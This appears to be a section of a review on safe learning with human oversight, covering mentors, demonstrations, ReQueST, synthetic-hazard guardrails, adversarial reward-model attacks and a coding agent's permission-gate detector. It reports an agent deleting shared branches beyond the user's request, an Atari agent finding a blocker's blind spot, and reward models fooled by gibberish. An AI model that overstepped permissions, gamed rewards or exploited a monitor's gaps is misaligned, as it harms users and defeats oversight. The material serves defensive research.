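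*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, the agent faces the same problem as the toy car did when it had to leave a square with no recorded moves. A mentor who knows the right move can solve this problem by choosing for the agent.

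For a run of T steps and a state described by n numbers, the limit on the number of requests grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, in a run of a million steps this gives:

| Numbers describing the state | Requests | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 32, as in the compressed racing images | 810,000 | 81% |

Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. They expect data recorded beforehand could greatly reduce how often it asks the mentor.

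The mentor has a harder job than ReQueST's user, who only has to recognise a bad outcome. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, while ReQueST's user finishes labelling before deployment.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

An expert can also demonstrate the task safely without saying what the hazard is. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability that a state came from the demonstrations, and uses the logarithm of that probability as a safety penalty. A state with a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than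 the most similar demonstrated one.

The agent learns from an expert's safe demonstrations, without hazard labels and without observing the cost of a violation. It still acts in the live environment throughout training, so it can run into the hazards that the expert avoided. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's method also starts from safe demonstrations, but generates alternative routes in a learned dynamics model.

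The table shows the results in test episodes after training. The human demonstrator's cost was 0 in every task.

| Task | Cost: ordinary agent | Cost: SafeQIL | Reward: ordinary agent | Reward: SafeQIL | Reward: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
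| Push an object with a car | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros reduced the safety cost in every task, but it stayed far above the human's cost of zero, and the agent barely performed the two car tasks. Forty safe demonstrations show where an expert went, but not which of the other places are dangerous. SafeQIL penalises a harmless detour and a real hazard alike if they are equally unfamiliar. A user could tell the program which one is dangerous by labelling one clip of each.

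### The routes side by side

The violation counts come from different tasks with different definitions of harm, so they cannot be used to rank these methods. The table compares what each method requires.

| Route | Who meets the hazard in training | Needed beforehand | What the person does, and when | If conditions change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning from observed costs | The agent | A way to measure cost, and a limit on it | Sets the limit before training | The agent can relearn, but through new violations |
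| Blocking, then a classifier | Nobody, if neither the person nor the classifier misses anything | A safe action to substitute | Watches every action early in training | The classifier may miss new hazards until the person labels more examples |
| Certified region (CRABS) | Nobody, if the model's range of predictions is right | A definition of the unsafe states and a safe starting policy | Defines the hazard before training | The certificate may be wrong until the model has new data |
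| ActSafe | The agent, in the first phase with images and occasionally later | A cost function and a safe starting policy | Defines the cost before training | New live data can correct the model, but the old forecasts may be too optimistic at first |
| Asking a mentor | Rarely the agent, if the mentor is safe | The class of policies the mentor might follow and a measure of similarity | Shows the right action whenever the agent asks | The agent asks again, if the new situation looks unfamiliar |
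| Safe demonstrations (SafeQIL) | The agent | The task reward | Demonstrates the task before training | The agent needs new demonstrations if the old behaviour is no longer safe |
| ReQueST | Possibly whoever collects the recordings | Recordings that show the hazard or come close to it | Labels imagined clips before deployment | New dynamics require new recordings, and new kinds of hazard require new labels |

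ReQueST is most useful when a person can recognise the hazard but can't define it, and has time to label clips but not to supervise the agent. If engineers can write down the unsafe states and already have a safe controller, as with many simple machines, using a certified region is more direct.

### What live learning can discover

Simulators rarely match the real world exactly, and As and colleagues argue that learning in the real environment lets an agent close the gap and adapt as conditions change. In ReQueST, the user cannot correct an environment model trained without any data on ice, because the inaccurate clips it generates look safe. A live car that slides from square 4 to square 5 and stops there has learned about the ice without causing harm.

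Live exploration works best when an agent gets a warning before serious harm occurs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after food poisoning, although their own model does not include this. Live experience comes too late if the agent's first sign of ice is the fall it needed to avoid.

Live learning can also expose hazards that nobody thought to depict. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. This looked so different from the labelled deaths that the Blocker did not block it, and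 the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward might have found the same trick in an imagined clip, but only if the environment model could depict that corner correctly. The live agent found it without such a model but died many times in the process, which matters little in an Atari game.

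### Combinations

Researchers have combined several of these approaches. In SABRE, Bennett and colleagues have the agent explore live and the user label its observations between episodes. MoP-RL mixes live exploration with imagined queries. *Parenting* adds human blocking to learning from preferences and tests the result in gridworlds, small maps made of squares.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an earlier proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from demonstrations. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combines blocking with a learned model of the environment, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies human intervention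 to mobile robots.

ReQueST could also prepare an agent for live learning. ActSafe starts from safe policies, which As and colleagues note could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. A policy planned with ReQueST's two models might serve the same purpose. ReQueST's reward model could supply the cost function that ActSafe takes as given, and a person could step in whenever the agent reached a state unlike any in the recordings. The ReQueST experiments ended when the agent was ready to act, so they did not test any of this.

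## The same idea for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an accident with a coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

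For a language-model agent, the state is the record of the run so far: the user's messages, the files and the tool outputs. An action is a tool call, and the hazard is an act such as deleting data or sending money to the wrong account. The environment model can be a second language model that generates the output a tool would return. Nobody has to record accidents to train it, because its training text already covers a great deal about how software behaves.

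Labelling is harder for language-model agents in one respect, because the same delete command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the user asked for. With a car, a picture of it on grass is enough to show that it has left the road.

### Emulated tools

ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) was an early example of this kind of simulator. It used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). A simulated test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do no outside harm. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

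People then checked the failures and judged that 68.8% of them were real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the reported failures, not of the safe runs. The check also does not cover dangers that the emulator failed to depict.

Most later safety tests run real code instead. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 and found only one that uses a language model to emulate the tools. They argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. As evidence, they cite OpenAgentSafety, where agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so. The tasks and agents differed from ToolEmu's, so realism may explain only part of the difference in results.

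Language-model simulators also offer inexpensive practice for training agents, but it is hard to keep them consistent. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) warns that long simulated runs can drift away from any environment that could exist. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of such simulators, cites evidence that predictions get worse as more linked changes have to be tracked. For example, an agent might delete a file and find it listed again twenty steps later. A labeller could easily miss this error because every reply would still read well, whereas a degraded scene in Rahtz and colleagues' arena looked like a jumble of colours.

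One remedy is to simulate only the tools that can't be run. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a collection of training environments, ordinary code runs most of the tools, and a language model supplies the replies for only 7.1% of them.

### A detector trained on inserted hazards

ToolEmu tested finished agents. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, used imagined hazards to train a detector that reads an agent's plan before the agent carries out any of it. They generated the training plans in three steps:

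1. A language model reads a description of a setting and its tools, then writes a user's request and a harmless plan for meeting it.
2. A program picks one of eight kinds of risk, such as a privacy violation or financial loss, and a language model rewrites the plan to include it. The model may change one step, change several steps in a row, abandon the task partway through for a harmful one, or corrupt the middle and keep the original last step so that the task still appears to end properly.
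3. Another model scores the result on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense after the change. A filter uses these scores to discard poor examples.

The label is the kind of risk that the program picked in step 2, so no user has to judge anything. Huang and colleagues used the model Mixtral-8x22B to produce about 20,000 plans this way, then trained a much smaller model, Safiron, on them. Safiron predicts whether a plan is risky, classifies the kind of risk and generates a reason.

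The test set contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight language models wrote them, often with one model writing the plan and another inserting the risk. Each pair of plans was kept only if all three human reviewers agreed on it. The table's last column follows from the other two columns and the proportion of risky plans in the test set.

| Detector | Risky plans caught | All plans classified correctly | Harmless plans flagged |
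|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 99.9% | 40.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 42.5% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 62.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 65.2% | 31% |
| Safiron | 97.3% | 94.9% | 7% |

Mixtral wrote the training data, but it flagged nearly every plan when asked to judge them. Inserting a hazard on request was apparently easier for a model here than telling whether a finished plan contained one, although reward modelling usually assumes that judging is easier than generating. That difference is a good reason to label each plan by whether a hazard was inserted.

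The comparison still favours Safiron. Its training plans contained the same eight kinds of risk as the test, inserted in the same four ways, and Mixtral was one of the eight models that wrote the test. The general-purpose models had no such training in what this test counts as harmless. The best filter that Huang and colleagues tried for step 3 was also trained on the reviewers' decisions about which candidate test plans to keep, so the test set was not completely separate from the training process.

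Safiron's 7% false-alarm rate would also be a nuisance in use. If ten plans in 10,000 were risky, it would catch nearly all ten but flag about 670 harmless ones. Huang and colleagues got the best balance by training on four risky plans for every harmless one. That mix raised the detection rate by 15 to 20 percentage points compared with three harmless plans for every risky one. Using five times as much data typically added only two to five points.

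They also ran a smaller test with hazards written by people. Two experts edited harmless plans into harmful ones for two multi-agent systems, giving 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each system. Accuracy was lower than on the main test but still above 90%. This is encouraging, although the plans the experts edited were synthetic.

A plan does not include the tools' replies, so a detector that reads only the plan cannot detect that a folder named "temp" holds the only copy of someone's work. *ToolSafe* (2026) and *StepGuard* (2026) check each tool call just before it runs, using the record so far as context. *StepGuard*'s error analysis suggests that its detector sometimes gave too much weight to sensitive tools or suspicious context, and too little to what the user had authorised. In 79 of the errors, the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely.

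### Blind spots in place of human error

Taking labels from a generator avoids some limits of human labelling, such as fatigue and slow reactions. But if the model that writes the "harmless" plans fails to recognise a danger, it may include that danger in them, and the detector will learn to treat it as safe. A test set from similar models would probably contain the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' reviewers could catch it in the test plans, but nobody reviewed the 20,000 training plans in the same way. The model that scored those plans had learned from another model's scores. The correlation between that other model's scores and people's scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, depending on the criterion and the group of reviewers.

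Work from 2026 tries to reduce this problem in several ways:

- *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 language models to write its examples. Each risky example comes with a harmless one that looks similar, to discourage the detector from reacting to surface features.
- *BARRED* has several models debate whether each label is correct.
- *Fence* (2026) trains its generator against a second model that tries to tell synthetic examples from real ones. This requires some real examples to begin with.
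- *AgentDoG* (2026) chooses the source of the risk, the type of failure and the consequence separately for each example, so that the data covers more than a few typical accidents.

Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes, and even a varied list of risks covers only what its designers thought of. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that most detectors check whether the agent is doing something forbidden, so they miss an agent that takes only permitted steps but never makes a required backup.

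### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a search much like the one ReQueST uses for its highest-reward queries, but on reward models that score a chatbot's answers. Developers use these models to train chatbots, and a chatbot can learn to exploit their mistakes. The hazard here is a bad answer that gets a high score, rather than a dangerous act.

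ReQueST improves a clip through many tiny changes, but a program cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Bukharin and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train another language model, the attacker, to write the answers. For each answer, the attacker receives

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. T is the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same question. The constant C is large enough that an answer with R₁ below T always earns less than one with R₁ above T. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the first model earns 21 if it scores −2 on the second, but −9 if it scores 1 on the second. The attacker thus learns to write answers that score above average on the first model and very low on the second. This objective combines ReQueST's searches for high reward and for disagreement.

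The researchers kept only answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as better. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

These new labels rest on the assumption that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it this much; no person supplied them. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption by using a third reward model to measure quality. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the extreme cases they kept but would be useless for ordinary ones.

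The attacker found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The table shows how often each judge rated the attacker's answer worse than the ordinary one, even though the reward model had scored it higher.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
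|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% may reflect a shared blind spot. Llama 405B comes from the same family as the reward model and missed its mistakes, most of which people noticed. This is a single case with about 50 answers judged by people, but a developer using only Llama 405B as the judge would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

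With the retrained reward models, chatbot training could continue for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. Scores on a standard test of reward models rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, presumably because the test contains few answers of the kind the attacker writes. The whole process needed three times as much computing as ordinary training, and it cannot find an answer that fools both reward models.

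*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested in 2016 searching for cases where a reward model and human judges disagree. Bukharin and colleagues considered relying on people for this too expensive and difficult. They replaced the human judges with the second reward model, which is why their method has that blind spot.

### Detection on real records

Huang and colleagues did not test Safiron on records of real accidents. Anthropic has published results from such a test for a different kind of detector, which is used in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code. This detector is a language model given written instructions to check risky types of command before they run. It was not trained on synthetic trajectories, so its results show how hard real records are to judge, but not how well Safiron would do on them.

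| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |

The miss rate was three times as high on the real actions as on the synthetic attempts. There were only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic attempts also involved a different hazard, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. The 52 actions were all ones that an employee refused or someone flagged later, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

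In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Synthetic training data would have to include requests like this, which permit only part of what the agent does, and a generator told to insert an obvious risk may rarely produce them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

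People can do much worse when they approve commands out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the detector blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, so their results are weak evidence about ReQueST users, whose job is to look for danger.

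In the same experiment, the detector missed 116 commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the detector's, they should have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only six. The commands that the detector missed seem to have been harder for people too, so adding a hurried human check would have helped less than you would expect from the separate figures.

Synthetic hazards can still improve a detector used on real work. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding records and gave Anthropic the ones the detector missed. Anthropic then changed the detector, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.
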